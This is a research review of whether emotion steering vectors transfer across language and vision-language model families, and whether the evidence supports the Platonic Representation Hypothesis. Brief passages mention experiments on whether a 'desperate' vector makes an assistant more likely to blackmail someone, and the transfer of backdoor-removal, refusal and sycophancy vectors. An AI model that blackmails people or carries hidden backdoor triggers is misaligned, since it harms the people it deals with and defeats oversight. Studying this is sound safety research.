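The same rotations, fitted only on pictures, also worked for vectors extracted from stories. When vectors from the Qwen3-Max stories were transferred from Ministral-3 to Qwen3-VL, they raised the matching emotion by 2.83 with the neutral-face rotation and 3.01 with the ImageNet one. The cosines between the transferred vectors and Qwen3-VL's own story vectors were just 0.21 and 0.29, respectively.

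Those low cosines are probably due more to a poor map than to differences between the models. The two related models' story vectors had a cosine of 0.93 before any mapping, so the best map must leave them almost unchanged. But the rotations fitted on pictures reduced the cosine to 0.27 and 0.35. Pictures apparently vary too little along many of the directions that distinguish emotional stories. After rotation, the vectors from InternVL3.5 still had about 70% of their unmapped effect in Qwen3-VL.

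### Is the held-out-emotion test sound?

Xing and colleagues also fitted rotations on the emotion vectors themselves, using five emotions to predict the sixth. From Ministral-3 to Qwen3-VL, the average held-out cosine was between 0.13 and 0.45, depending on the source of the stories or images. Every score was at least 2.6 standard deviations above the average for shuffled labels.

Subtracting the average of all six vectors from each one can invalidate such a test, because the six then sum to zero and any five determine the sixth. According to the appendices, the researchers built all six vectors this way, including the held-out one. They then scaled each vector to length 1, so the sum is only approximately zero, but the other five still approximately determine the held-out vector.

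The researchers prevented the automatic success by centring the five training vectors again before each fit, this time on their own average. That average points almost directly away from the held-out vector, so subtracting it removes the information that would have revealed that vector. The shuffled labels are a second safeguard, since shuffled vectors also add up to zero. Controls with random vectors scored 0.00 to 0.02, but they are a weak test for this problem because independent random vectors don't add up to zero.

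The extra centring makes the test very strict. If all six emotions were equally far apart in both models, the held-out vector would be at right angles to everything in the fit, and the score would be about zero even though the two geometries were identical. The test can succeed only because some emotions are closer together than others. For example, fear is closer to surprise than to happiness.

We can estimate the highest score that two models with identical geometry but unrelated coordinates could get. The fit determines where to put only the part of the held-out vector that lies in the directions spanned by the five re-centred vectors. If *p*₁ to *p*₅ are the shares of variance along the five principal components of the emotion vectors, the average held-out cosine can be at most about:

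1 − 25 / (1/*p*₁ + 1/*p*₂ + 1/*p*₃ + 1/*p*₄ + 1/*p*₅)

With equal shares of 0.2, this gives zero, as it should. The variance shares that Xing and colleagues report give these limits:

| Source of the emotion vectors | Held-out cosine, Ministral-3 to Qwen3-VL | Limit from Qwen3-VL's shares | Limit from Ministral-3's shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro stories | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Qwen3-Max stories | 0.34 | 0.39 | 0.34 |
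| Qwen3-VL stories | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.40 |
| AffectNet faces | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.35 |
| RAF-DB faces | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| Generated portraits | 0.45 | 0.62 | 0.51 |
| Generated scenes | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.46 |

With six emotions, the highest possible score on this test is not much above the average of 0.31. Most of the scores are close to that limit, so the average doesn't mean that the two models agree only weakly.

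However, the held-out score adds little to RSA. When two models have unrelated coordinates, the score depends almost entirely on the angles among the emotions within each model, which the similarity tables already contain. Steering with rotations fitted on pictures is stronger evidence because it tests something those tables leave out.

Fitting a rotation on all six emotions and scoring it on the same six is uninformative. This method gave cosines of 0.98 or higher, but replacing one model's vectors with random ones still gave 0.87.

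### Averaging three models and steering a fourth

If the models represent the same emotions in corresponding directions, averaging their vectors should keep what they share and cancel some of the rest. Xing and colleagues rotated the picture activations of all three models into a common set of coordinates. They then applied the same rotations to the emotion vectors and averaged them over the three models and seven sources to get one "consensus" vector per emotion.

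The consensus vectors raised the matching emotion by 5.60 when mapped back into Qwen3-VL, more than the 4.96 from the model's own AffectNet vectors. This doesn't test transfer, because a third of the averaged vectors came from Qwen3-VL and another third from its relative, InternVL3.5.

Google's Gemma-3 is a better test, since neither the 12B nor the 27B version contributed to the average. The researchers used Gemma-3's activations only to fit a map from the common coordinates to its own. They also steered it with AffectNet vectors from each of the three models separately. Each vector's length was one-tenth of the residual stream's average length.

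| Vector added | Gemma-3 12B: cosine | Gemma-3 12B: effect | Gemma-3 27B: cosine | Gemma-3 27B: effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3's own | 1 | +3.66 | 1 | +4.04 |
| Consensus, neutral-face map | 0.63 | +3.59 | 0.59 | +3.47 |
| Consensus, ImageNet map | 0.42 | +3.35 | 0.39 | +3.16 |
| One model, neutral-face map | 0.70 to 0.75 | +2.66 to +2.90 | 0.66 to 0.73 | +2.39 to +3.01 |
| One model, ImageNet map | 0.37 to 0.50 | +1.67 to +2.15 | 0.34 to 0.43 | +1.67 to +2.14 |
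| Random | – | −0.03 | – | +0.39 |

This is the best evidence so far that emotion steering can transfer between model families. In Gemma-3 12B, the consensus vectors had 92% to 98% of the effect of the model's own vectors. In the 27B version, they had 78% to 86%. The consensus vectors did not lower competing emotions on average, but Gemma-3's own vectors barely did so either.

With the neutral-face map, the consensus vectors steered Gemma-3 better than any single model's vectors, even though they had lower cosine similarity to Gemma-3's own vectors. This is probably because Gemma-3's own vectors and the single-model vectors all came from AffectNet. Some of their similarity may reflect peculiarities of those photographs, which raise the cosine without affecting the model's answers about a face. Averaging over seven sources removes much of this effect.

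It also means that the comparison slightly favors the consensus vectors, because they drew on seven sources while Gemma-3's own vectors drew on only one. Averaging Gemma-3's vectors over the same seven sources would give a fairer upper limit.

### Why a modest cosine can be enough

The cosine of 0.47 between the mapped vector and the target model's own vector is far higher than expected by chance. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.016 in absolute value.

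Part of its surprisingly large effect comes from how models respond to stronger steering. A unit vector with a cosine of 0.47 to Qwen3-VL's own vector is 0.47 times that vector plus a perpendicular part. If the perpendicular part had no effect, steering at strength 0.5 would be like using Qwen3-VL's own vector at about 0.24.

Qwen3-VL's own vectors raised the matching emotion by 1.66 at strength 0.1 and 4.96 at strength 0.5, so five times the strength had only three times the effect. A straight line between those two points gives about +2.8 at strength 0.24, and the ImageNet rotation achieved +3.33. For the neutral-face rotation, which has a cosine of 0.70, the same method gives +3.7, and the measured effect was +4.11. The true curve probably bends above the straight line, so the cosine and the smaller gains at higher strengths together explain most of the effect.

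Within Qwen3-VL, vectors from its own stories have a cosine similarity of only 0.25 with its AffectNet vectors, but steering with them raised the matching emotion by 4.77, almost as much as steering with the AffectNet vectors did. A poor map can't explain the low similarity, because no map was involved.

Two vectors can differ greatly and still have the same effect if they differ mainly in directions that the later layers don't use. Suppose only the first of three coordinates affects the answer. The vectors (0.6, 0.8, 0) and (0.6, 0, 0.8) have a cosine similarity of 0.36 but steer equally well.

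Xing and colleagues tested this idea by splitting each of Qwen3-VL's AffectNet vectors into a shared part, which lay within the space spanned by the differences among the consensus vectors (at most five dimensions), and a remainder outside that space. With the neutral-face alignment, the cosine between a vector and its shared part averaged 0.77, so the remainder made up roughly 40% of the squared length. The shared part alone raised the matching emotion by 5.14, slightly more than the whole vector did, while the remainder alone raised it by only 0.68.

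So a large share of each vector contributes little to steering, and models can disagree about that share without affecting transfer.

### Naming an emotion in a face is a narrow test

Xing and colleagues tested six emotions that differ a lot from each other, so their results can't show whether a map would preserve the difference between guilt and shame, or between nervousness and dread. All five models also process images, and the researchers measured steering mostly by the word a model chose for a face.

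A large average shift in log-probability doesn't always change a model's answer, and an average over six emotions can hide a failure on one of them. Steering Qwen3-VL with its own vectors to call 3,500 AffectNet faces disgusted succeeded on only 32 (0.9%). For the other five emotions, the success rate was between 14% and 60%.

The researchers tested more than emotion naming when they steered Qwen3-VL with its own vectors. Steering changed the model's emotion label for 47% of RAF-DB faces on average, but changed its answer about the person's gender for only 2%. Adding anger or fear also made "dangerous" more likely relative to "safe", while adding happiness made it less likely. For transferred vectors, the only evidence of wider effects is a few written explanations produced with the consensus vectors.

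Anthropic's experiments on Claude tested a different kind of effect, such as whether a "desperate" vector makes an assistant more likely to blackmail someone. No one seems to have tested whether a vector from one model family can change another family's behavior in this way. Some spillover is likely, because steering the image with Qwen3-VL's own vectors raised the matching emotion by 2.37 when the question was about the person in the picture, and still raised it by 1.61 when the question was about the assistant's feelings.

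### Happiness and fear in text models

*Cross-model Transferability among Large Language Models on the Platonic Representations of Concepts* (Huang, Huang et al., 2025) transferred steering vectors for eleven concepts, including happiness and fear, between the chat versions of Llama 2 7B, Qwen2 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. The vectors came from pairs of contrasting prompts, such as instructions to pretend to be happy or sad. GPT-4o mini scored how strongly the steered responses expressed the emotion, from 0 to 10.

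They carried the vectors with a linear map fitted by least squares, without a penalty. In the main experiment, they fitted it on the same texts that had produced the vector. The following averages are based on their scores for each pair of models:

| Average rise in emotion score | Happiness | Fear |
|---|---|---|
| Target model's own vector | 3.1 | 3.0 |
| Transferred, map fitted on the same concept's texts | 3.4 | 3.8 |
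| Transferred, map fitted on another concept's texts | 1.3 | 0.4 |

The method could produce the apparently excellent transfer in the second row even if the two models had nothing in common. If there are fewer texts than coordinates, an unpenalised map can reproduce the target's activations exactly on every text. A steering vector is a weighted sum of the source's activations on those texts, so the map turns it into the same weighted sum of the target's activations. When the vector is a difference between two averages, the result is the target's own steering vector.

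The scores for the behavioural concepts are consistent with this. For survival instinct, Llama 2's own vector gave a probability of 60.00%, and the vectors from the other two models gave 59.95% and 59.97%. For the emotions, the match may not be exact, because the method used a principal component instead of an average difference. But the mapped vector would still be a mixture of the target's own differences between happy and sad prompts.

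Huang and colleagues also chose the steering strength for each emotion by hand. That may be why the transferred vector outscored the target model's own vector in nine of the twelve emotion tests.

The third row is a fairer test, and the results are much weaker. Fear rose by more than 0.3 points in only one of the six pairs, from Llama 2 to Llama 3.1, and fell slightly in two. Happiness transferred well from Llama 3.1 to Qwen2, with a rise of 3.6, but hardly at all from Llama 2 to Qwen2. Huang and colleagues' conclusion that the maps generalise strongly is therefore too optimistic for emotions. They base it on all the concepts together, where transfer failed in only 17 of 216 cases.

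The poor results for fear may come from how the map was fitted rather than from a difference in how the models represent fear. Texts about another concept may hardly vary in fear, so the map may not have learned to transfer it. Fitting the map on a broad collection of text would help to separate the two explanations. Sadeghi and Becker did this for sentiment with Wikipedia sentences, and most of the steering effect survived, but sentiment is a single distinction between pleasant and unpleasant, so the result may not extend to fear.

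### Other ways to carry a steering vector

Some researchers have transferred steering vectors for behaviours other than emotions from one model to another. Lee, Weber and colleagues (2025), in *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings*, did this with a linear map from one model's unembedding vectors to the other's. Unembedding vectors are the fixed vectors that a model compares with its final residual stream to score each possible next token. They fitted the map by least squares on the vectors for the same 100,000 tokens in both models, without running either model on any text.

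This map can transfer a steering vector between models because the unembedding vectors are in the same space as the residual stream. Lee and colleagues used it to steer behaviours such as refusal and sycophancy in Llama 3 8B with vectors from the 1B and 3B models. They also reduced toxic output in GPT-2 models.

The method takes little compute and would be easy to try on emotions, but the paper's tests covered only families whose models share a tokenizer. The two smaller Llama models are also derived from the 8B model, so good transfer among these models is unsurprising. Using the method between Llama and Gemma would require restricting the fit to tokens in both vocabularies.

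In *Activation Space Interventions Can Be Transferred Between Large Language Models*, Oozeer, Nathawani and colleagues (2025) learned maps from one model's activations to another's. They used them to transfer vectors that make a model refuse harmful requests and vectors that remove a backdoor, a hidden behaviour set off by a particular trigger. These results make it more plausible that emotion vectors would transfer between text models, but refusal and backdoors are each a single behaviour, so transferring them doesn't require a map to distinguish several similar concepts.

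### What a claim of transfer needs

A high success rate after steering means little unless we know how often the unsteered model shows the same behaviour. Suppose the target model shows the intended behaviour in 66% of responses without steering, 68% with its own vector and 70% with a transferred vector. The two vectors have similar success rates, but there was hardly any steering effect to transfer.

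The map also has to be fitted on data that can't reveal the concept's direction in the target model. A rotation fitted on ImageNet meets this condition, but a flexible map fitted on the concept's own examples may not. Comparing the result with random rotations and random vectors of the same length shows whether the effect depends on the right map. Xing and colleagues ran both controls. Huang and colleagues tried random maps for the seven behavioural concepts, but not for happiness or fear.

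Comparing vectors at a single strength can mislead, because the effect levels off as strength increases. In *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents*, Pinto (2026) compared the effects of the same vectors in ordinary chat and in tool-using agents within the same model. In Llama 3.1 8B, the ratio between the two effects ranged from 0.07 to 1.11 depending on the strength. The same problem could affect the percentages for transfer between models. Pinto notes that Ayushi Agarwal's *Cross-Architecture Steering Transfer in Language Models* (2026) summarises its results by a win rate at a chosen strength. Plotting effect against strength for both the transferred vector and the target model's own vector would be better. Comparing vectors that disturb unrelated text equally, as Sadeghi and Becker do, is another way to make the comparison fair.

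Researchers also need to measure a vector's effect in more than one way. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) found that steering often biases a model towards a particular label instead of correcting its reasoning. Similarly, an "angry" vector might mainly make the word "angry" more likely. Asking the model for a related judgement, such as whether a scene is dangerous, helps rule this out.

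Whether transfer appears to work can depend on the choice of layers. *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps* (2026) compares several methods for transferring a vector that affects refusals. From Llama 3.2 1B to Qwen2.5 7B, the success rate ranged from below 1% to 77% depending on the method, so a single failed attempt is weak evidence that two models are incompatible.

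Steering vectors can also fail to transfer between related models. In *Static Unit-Scale Bias Steering Transfers Poorly to a Reasoning-Distilled LLM*, Liu and Sreedhar found that a direction for cognitive biases controlled an instruction-tuned model but did not transfer cleanly to a related model trained for reasoning. Within the Gemma 2 family, Chen and colleagues found that the 2B model's own vector for switching between English and Bulgarian worked 31% of the time, while the one transferred from the 9B model worked 1% of the time.

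## Do the results support the hypothesis that representations converge?

The results support part of the hypothesis. Language models from different developers broadly agree on how emotions relate to each other, as the hypothesis predicts. But there is little sign that better models agree more about emotions, and the existing studies can't show whether the models agree because they represent the same world or because they were trained on similar text.

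Four MIT researchers proposed the hypothesis in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024). They argue that neural networks are converging on "a shared statistical model of reality", even when they learn from different data and for different purposes. The name refers to Plato's cave, where prisoners see only the shadows of objects outside. In this analogy, photographs and sentences are shadows of the events they record. Phillip Isola, one of the four, told Quanta Magazine that language and vision models align because "they're both shadows of the same world" (*Distinct AI Models Seem To Converge On How They Encode Reality*, 2026).

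### Agreement between pictures and captions

The original evidence comes from 1,024 captioned pictures on Wikipedia. Huh and colleagues ran the pictures through vision models and the captions through language models. For each item, they listed the ten nearest other items in each model. The nearest-neighbour score is the average share of these ten that appeared on both lists. Two unrelated models would score 10/1,023, or about 0.01.

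The score rose steadily as the language models got better at predicting text, but it reached only 0.16 out of a possible 1. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining gap is noise or a sign of major differences. They also compared 78 vision models with each other and found that the models that solved more tasks had more similar representations.

### Why models might converge

Huh and colleagues give three arguments that representations converge. The first is that the more tasks a model is trained on, the fewer representations work for all of them. The second is that if a best representation exists, larger models are more likely to find it. The third is that training favours simple solutions, which stops large models from settling on needlessly complicated ones.

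These arguments make convergence plausible, but "fewer solutions" can still mean more than one. They also suggest that models should agree most on distinctions that often help with prediction. Confusing fear with joy would worsen a model's predictions in many stories, while confusing guilt with shame would do so much less often, so training puts less pressure on models to represent the difference between guilt and shame in the same way.

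Huh and colleagues also work out what the shared representation could be in an idealised world. They consider a model that learns to tell pairs of observations that occurred close together from pairs drawn at random. With enough data, the dot product between its vectors for *a* and *b* becomes:

*f*(*a*) · *f*(*b*) = log [ *P*(*a*, *b*) / (*P*(*a*) *P*(*b*)) ] + constant

The ratio in square brackets is how many times more often the two words occur together than they would by chance. Suppose "afraid" appears in 1% of passages, "trembling" in 0.5%, and both in 0.1%. By chance, both would appear in only 0.005% of passages, so the ratio is 20 and its natural logarithm is about 3.

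If every event has exactly one description and exactly one picture, these frequencies are the same for words and images. A text model and a vision model would then learn the same table of dot products, even though neither was trained on the other's data. Real captions leave things out, and many different pictures fit the same caption, so the proof doesn't apply directly. Huh and colleagues acknowledge this, and found that more detailed captions made the two models' representations more similar.

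The Platonic Representation Hypothesis illustrates this convergence with colour. If colours are arranged by how often their names occur together in text, the result roughly matches how similar people perceive them to be. The same is true if they are arranged by how often they occur together in photographs.

### How much of the trend is chance?

Gröger and colleagues repeated the comparison on 204 pairs of vision and language models and corrected each score for chance. Better models tend to have more coordinates, which raises CKA's chance level and can make them look more alike even if nothing else changes.

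The correction weakened the trend for measures of overall geometry. The correlation with language-model capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 for CKA and from 0.89 to 0.39 for Procrustes distance, but stayed near 0.85 for the nearest-neighbour score. As capability increased, the models' representations became more similar in which items were neighbours, but not in how far apart the items were. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose that models converge only on local neighbourhoods. They call this a refinement of the original hypothesis, since two models with the same overall geometry would also have the same neighbourhoods.

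Shi and colleagues, who did not propose the hypothesis, give the most detailed reply. They consider convergence of the overall geometry an open question, because the correction can erase a real trend. They also point out that the original claim was about agreement on all distances, while the main evidence for it was agreement on neighbours, a much weaker condition.

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that the contrast between local and global is misleading. It links all the items in each model into a tree with the shortest possible total length, then counts the links that two models share. This measure covers the whole dataset, and it rose with capability even after the correction for chance. The trend flattened when linked items also had to be at similar distances in both models. However, Shi and colleagues found that about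 88% of the shared links join an item to its nearest neighbour, so the tree adds little to the nearest-neighbour score.

A high RSA score in the emotion studies is compatible with all of these positions, because rank correlations ignore exact distances.

### A larger collection of pictures

In a small collection, two models may share a nearest neighbour for an item only because nothing closer is available. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) tested this by enlarging the collection to 15 million items. The nearest-neighbour score between a vision model and a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of language models and pairs of vision models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger collections.

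Shi and colleagues reply that comparing ten neighbours out of 15 million is a far finer test than comparing ten out of 1,024, which explains at least part of the drop. Koepke and colleagues agree that the score is stable when the number of neighbours grows with the collection. They conclude that text and image models share broad categories but arrange the details differently. Their conclusion is supported by the scores for models of the same kind, which stayed stable even on the finer test.

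They also used 55 language models to check whether the upward trend had continued. On four tests of knowledge and reasoning, newer models didn't follow the line fitted to the older ones, and their agreement with vision models levelled off. On two measures closer to ordinary text prediction, the trend partly continued.

Isola defended the hypothesis in Quanta Magazine before these 2026 papers appeared, arguing that what models have in common explains more than their differences do. Alexei Efros, who co-wrote *Back into Plato's Cave*, objected that Wikipedia's pictures and captions contain similar information by design, whereas much of what we see is hard to put into words.

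The strongest agreement Koepke and colleagues report is between language models. When six language models were given captions of pictures from the same category, such as one breed of dog, RSA scores between models from different families were 0.94 to 0.98. High agreement on emotions would therefore be unsurprising among models that all learned from text.

### What do sixteen language models agree on?

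Wu and Khosla found much weaker agreement between models on fine detail than on overall structure. They compared 16 language models: eight older BERT-type models (which fill in missing words), two GPT-2 models, and six recent Llama, Qwen and Mistral models. Over all pairs of 10,000 sentences from the web, the average RSA score was about 0.53. They then used their new neighbourhood-weighted RSA, which counts only nearby pairs or gives them more weight. The average score fell to about 0.31 with the nearest 20% of sentences and about 0.10 with the nearest 0.5%.

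The 0.10 probably understates the local agreement, because this version of the method keeps a pair if the sentences are close in *either* model. If two models were unrelated, almost every selected pair would be close in one model and an ordinary distance apart in the other. In an idealised case, the score would then be about −0.6 instead of 0. The other version doesn't have this bias, because it weights each pair by exp(−(*D*ᴬ + *D*ᴮ)/2*τ*), where *D* is the distance in each model and a smaller *τ* gives closer pairs more weight. It showed the same rise from local to global agreement, so the gap is real. But the distances between nearby sentences are similar, so small differences between models can easily reorder them.

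The choice of models and layers may explain why these scores are so much lower than those of Koepke and colleagues. Half of Wu and Khosla's models are older and have a different design. RSA generally fell with depth, and their main results come from the next-to-last layer, whereas Jeong compared emotions nearer the middle of each network.

The second new method, counterfactual RSA, tests which properties of a sentence the agreement depends on. It correlates model A's distances between the original sentences with model B's distances from each original sentence to an altered version of every other one. If the alteration removes something that both models represent, the correlation falls.

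Changing "The president advised the doctor" to "The doctor advised the president" barely changed the score, and neither did reversing the order of two sentences or rearranging clauses. Changes like replacing "Nobody is riding the bicycle" with "A person is riding the bicycle" lowered the score much more, from 0.43 to 0.18.

The result shows that roles contribute little to the agreement that RSA measures, but not that the models disagree about who advised whom. Sentences about presidents and doctors are far from most other sentences regardless of who has which role, so swapping the roles may move a sentence too little to affect the overall ranking.

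Wu and Khosla also changed the wording more drastically:

| First model reads | Second model reads | RSA |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences | The same sentences | 0.47 |
| Sentences | Paraphrases | 0.44 |
| Sentences | The same words, scrambled | 0.22 |
| Lists of real words | The same lists | 0.38 |
| Sentences with invented content words | The same sentences | 0.34 |
| Lists of invented words | The same lists | 0.31 |

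The first three rows and the last three use different sentences, so small differences between the two groups mean little. The small drop for paraphrases suggests that the models share more than a response to particular words. But the score of 0.31 for lists of invented words means that models can agree to some extent even on text with almost no meaning, and this may be because they all respond to length and spelling, for example.

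Both findings suggest ways to check the emotion results. Researchers could scramble the words in every emotional story and see how much of the agreement between Llama and Mistral remains. They could also use counterfactual RSA on pairs such as "Everyone was afraid" and "Nobody was afraid", which share most of their words but describe different feelings.

### Do better models agree more about emotions?

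The evidence so far doesn't show that emotion representations become more similar as models become more capable. In Jeong's study, representations were no more similar in pairs that included a larger model than in pairs of small ones, once the two related Llamas are left out.

Jeong does report strong correlations with size across the twelve models for two other measurements, −0.88 for anisotropy and −0.89 for the spread of the values in the emotion tables. But each measurement describes a single model, and every model could become less anisotropic as it grew without becoming more like the others. The twelve models are also six pairs of base and tuned versions, so they provide fewer than twelve independent observations.

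A range of 1 to 8 billion parameters may be too narrow to reveal a trend. Agreement on valence could also reach its maximum in small models, since even much simpler word vectors capture valence. If capability affects agreement, the effect is more likely to show in arousal or in distinctions among unpleasant emotions. Testing this would require giving the same passages to models from several families with a wide range of abilities, and scoring agreement on arousal and on these distinctions separately.

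### Does the agreement survive different training data?

Quanta Magazine explains that if stronger models trained on the same data are more alike, they may just be better at picking up the quirks of that data. Convergence between models trained on different data is better evidence that they have learned something about the world.

Some evidence from outside emotion research supports the hypothesis. Huh and colleagues cite a 2015 experiment by Lenc and Vedaldi, who joined the early layers of one vision model to the later layers of another with a small learned layer in between. One model had learned from ImageNet, a collection organised mainly by object, and the other from Places-365, a collection of scenes. The combined model still performed well. Huh and colleagues also describe work by Moschella and colleagues in which part of an English text model worked with part of a French one, with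 no learned layer between them.

Developers haven't published the full training data for most of the models in Jeong's emotion comparison, so we can't tell how much of it the models share. Apertus is more useful because its training data is public, but its match with human ratings is weak evidence of how closely it agrees with any other model. The OLMo models also have public training data, so a good next step would be to compare the emotion tables from Apertus and OLMo directly and measure how much training text they have in common.

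Even two models with no documents in common might not provide a strong test, because random halves of a large web sample would have nearly the same word statistics. Training one model on fiction and the other on news, or each on a different language, would be more informative. If the models still placed guilt and shame in the same positions, the similarity could not be due to both having learned the habits of one kind of writing.

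### Does it extend from text to pictures?

Xing and colleagues found partly similar emotion geometry for stories and photographs, and rotations fitted on photographs could transfer vectors from stories. But each of their models contains a language model and has learned to connect images with text. The original hypothesis makes the stronger prediction that a vision model trained without any text should have representations similar to those of a language model trained without any images.

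Researchers could test this without captioned pictures by averaging a vision model's activations over photographs of fearful faces and a language model's over stories about fear, then doing the same for other emotions. The emotion labels would pair the two models' averages. The usual six basic emotions would give only 15 distances to compare, and some emotions may not have a distinctive appearance. The results of Koepke and colleagues suggest that the two models' representations would match more in broad groups than in details.

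*The Wittgensteinian Representation Hypothesis* (2026) proposes that models of images and other data converge towards the structure of language as they improve. An advantage of this version of the convergence hypothesis is that researchers can measure language representations directly, but not the "statistical structure of reality". If it's right, agreement between text and image models wouldn't show that both had independently recovered the structure of the world.

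### A shared world or shared text?

Both explanations predict that two language models will have similar representations. In the idealised theory of Huh and colleagues, a text model learns how often words occur together. This reflects the world only to the extent that words occur together when the things they describe occur together. So if Llama and Mistral both place fear near anxiety, they may have learned something about fear, or only that people mention fear and anxiety together.

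We can check what text says about colour against light measurements and camera images, but we have no equivalent for emotions. The usual standard is human ratings of emotion words, and the raters speak the same language as the people who wrote the training text. A match between the model and the ratings could therefore come from the feelings themselves or from how people talk about them.

People who write about grief have often felt it, so the statistics of text carry some information about real feelings. But they also reflect the conventions of writing. Novels may describe terror more often than mild boredom, and people may hide envy or shame. To tell whether models' representations are similar because of the emotions themselves or because of how people write about them, researchers would need emotions that feel alike but appear in different contexts in text, or the reverse.

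*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) makes a more general philosophical argument that measures based on correlation can't determine what a representation is about. If something inside a model responds both to dogs and to foxes seen at night, we can't tell from correlations alone whether it stands for "dog" or for "dog or fox at night". Similarly, a "fear" vector might stand for fear or for the way people write about fear, and finding the same vector in two models wouldn't settle which.

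*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that different systems share structure but rejects the claim that they are converging on reality. It objects that models can't converge on the probability distribution over events, because that distribution is not itself a representation. The formula for dot products partly answers this objection by giving models a definite representation to converge on. But this answer depends on the idealised match between events and descriptions, which is least convincing for private feelings.

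### Judgments about 2,180 videos

Brain activity is one source of evidence about emotion that doesn't come from words. *Bridging the behavior-neural gap* (Du, Lu et al., 2025) used brain recordings from five people who had watched 2,180 emotional videos. The study also had two models pick the odd one out of three videos at a time. Qwen2-VL, which processes images as well as text, was given the videos and made 7.1 million judgments. Llama 3.1 was given written descriptions and made 5.5 million.

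The researchers turned each model's judgments into a map with 30 dimensions. In both maps, videos that people associated with the same emotion tended to be close together. For 72% of videos in Llama's map and 70% in Qwen2-VL's, the right emotion category was among the three whose average positions were nearest to the video. Picking three of the 34 categories at random would include the right one about 9% of the time.

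Du and colleagues then used RSA to compare the maps with brain activity. Qwen2-VL's map matched brain activity better than Llama's map and maps based on human ratings of the same videos. They interpret the advantage over Llama as evidence that a model needs visual experience to represent emotion as the brain does.

A simpler explanation is that Qwen2-VL saw the videos, as the people in the scanner did, while Llama had only a short description. Giving Qwen2-VL the same descriptions would show whether its training or just its input made the difference. The comparison with people is also less direct than it sounds, because the researchers simulated the human odd-one-out judgments from existing ratings.

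A later version, *Multimodal large language models converge on the human-like geometry of abstract emotion*, adds 30,000 judgments from 100 people. Its abstract describes the match with brain activity more cautiously, as equal to or better than that of human ratings. The later version also compares Qwen2-VL's map with maps based on the objects, motion and meaning in each video, and Qwen2-VL's map did better overall.

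"Converge" in that title means that the models resemble people, not that they become more alike as they improve. The study is still useful because both models recovered much of the human arrangement from different inputs. However, Qwen2-VL has learned from a great deal of text, so the study doesn't test vision without language.

In *Correspondence of high-dimensional emotion structures elicited by video clips*, Asanuma, Koide-Majima and colleagues (2025) tested how detailed such a match is. They asked models such as Gemini to estimate what viewers would feel during each video. They then matched the videos in the model's map to those in the human map using only the distances between videos within each map, without labels showing which video was which. This worked well for matching videos to others that evoke similar emotions, but less well for finding the exact video.

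People don't agree perfectly either. For 550 videos, the distance tables of two groups of viewers correlated at 0.86, yet the same matching method paired only 16% of videos with themselves, and 66% with a video from the same emotional category, out of ten. Two groups' tables can therefore correlate highly even when the groups disagree a lot about individual items, and the same may be true of two language models.

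### Common descent, overlapping text and emotion words

Common descent explains some of the highest scores, such as those among the Gemma 2 models, but not the general pattern. No known line of descent connects Qwen 2.5, SmolLM2, Mistral and Llama, yet their emotion tables are fairly similar.

Overlapping training text is harder to rule out. It could explain the agreement between every pair of language models, including any finer distinctions they share. It's also compatible with the convergence hypothesis, under which models learn the statistics behind their data. The two explanations predict different results only when the training data differ, and the emotion studies haven't controlled for this overlap.

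The structure of emotion words probably explains much of the agreement on valence, because pleasant words tend to appear with other pleasant words. Vocabulary explains arousal less well, because arousal became clear in Gemma 2 only in layers after the embedding table.

These explanations can all be true at once, and together they account for most of what researchers have measured. Any competent model of human text would learn which emotion words are pleasant and which contexts they share. Different model families would then arrange emotions in broadly similar ways, and related models would be more similar still, even if models did not converge further as they improved. The emotion results fit the convergence hypothesis, but they would look much the same if models had only learned similar things from similar text.
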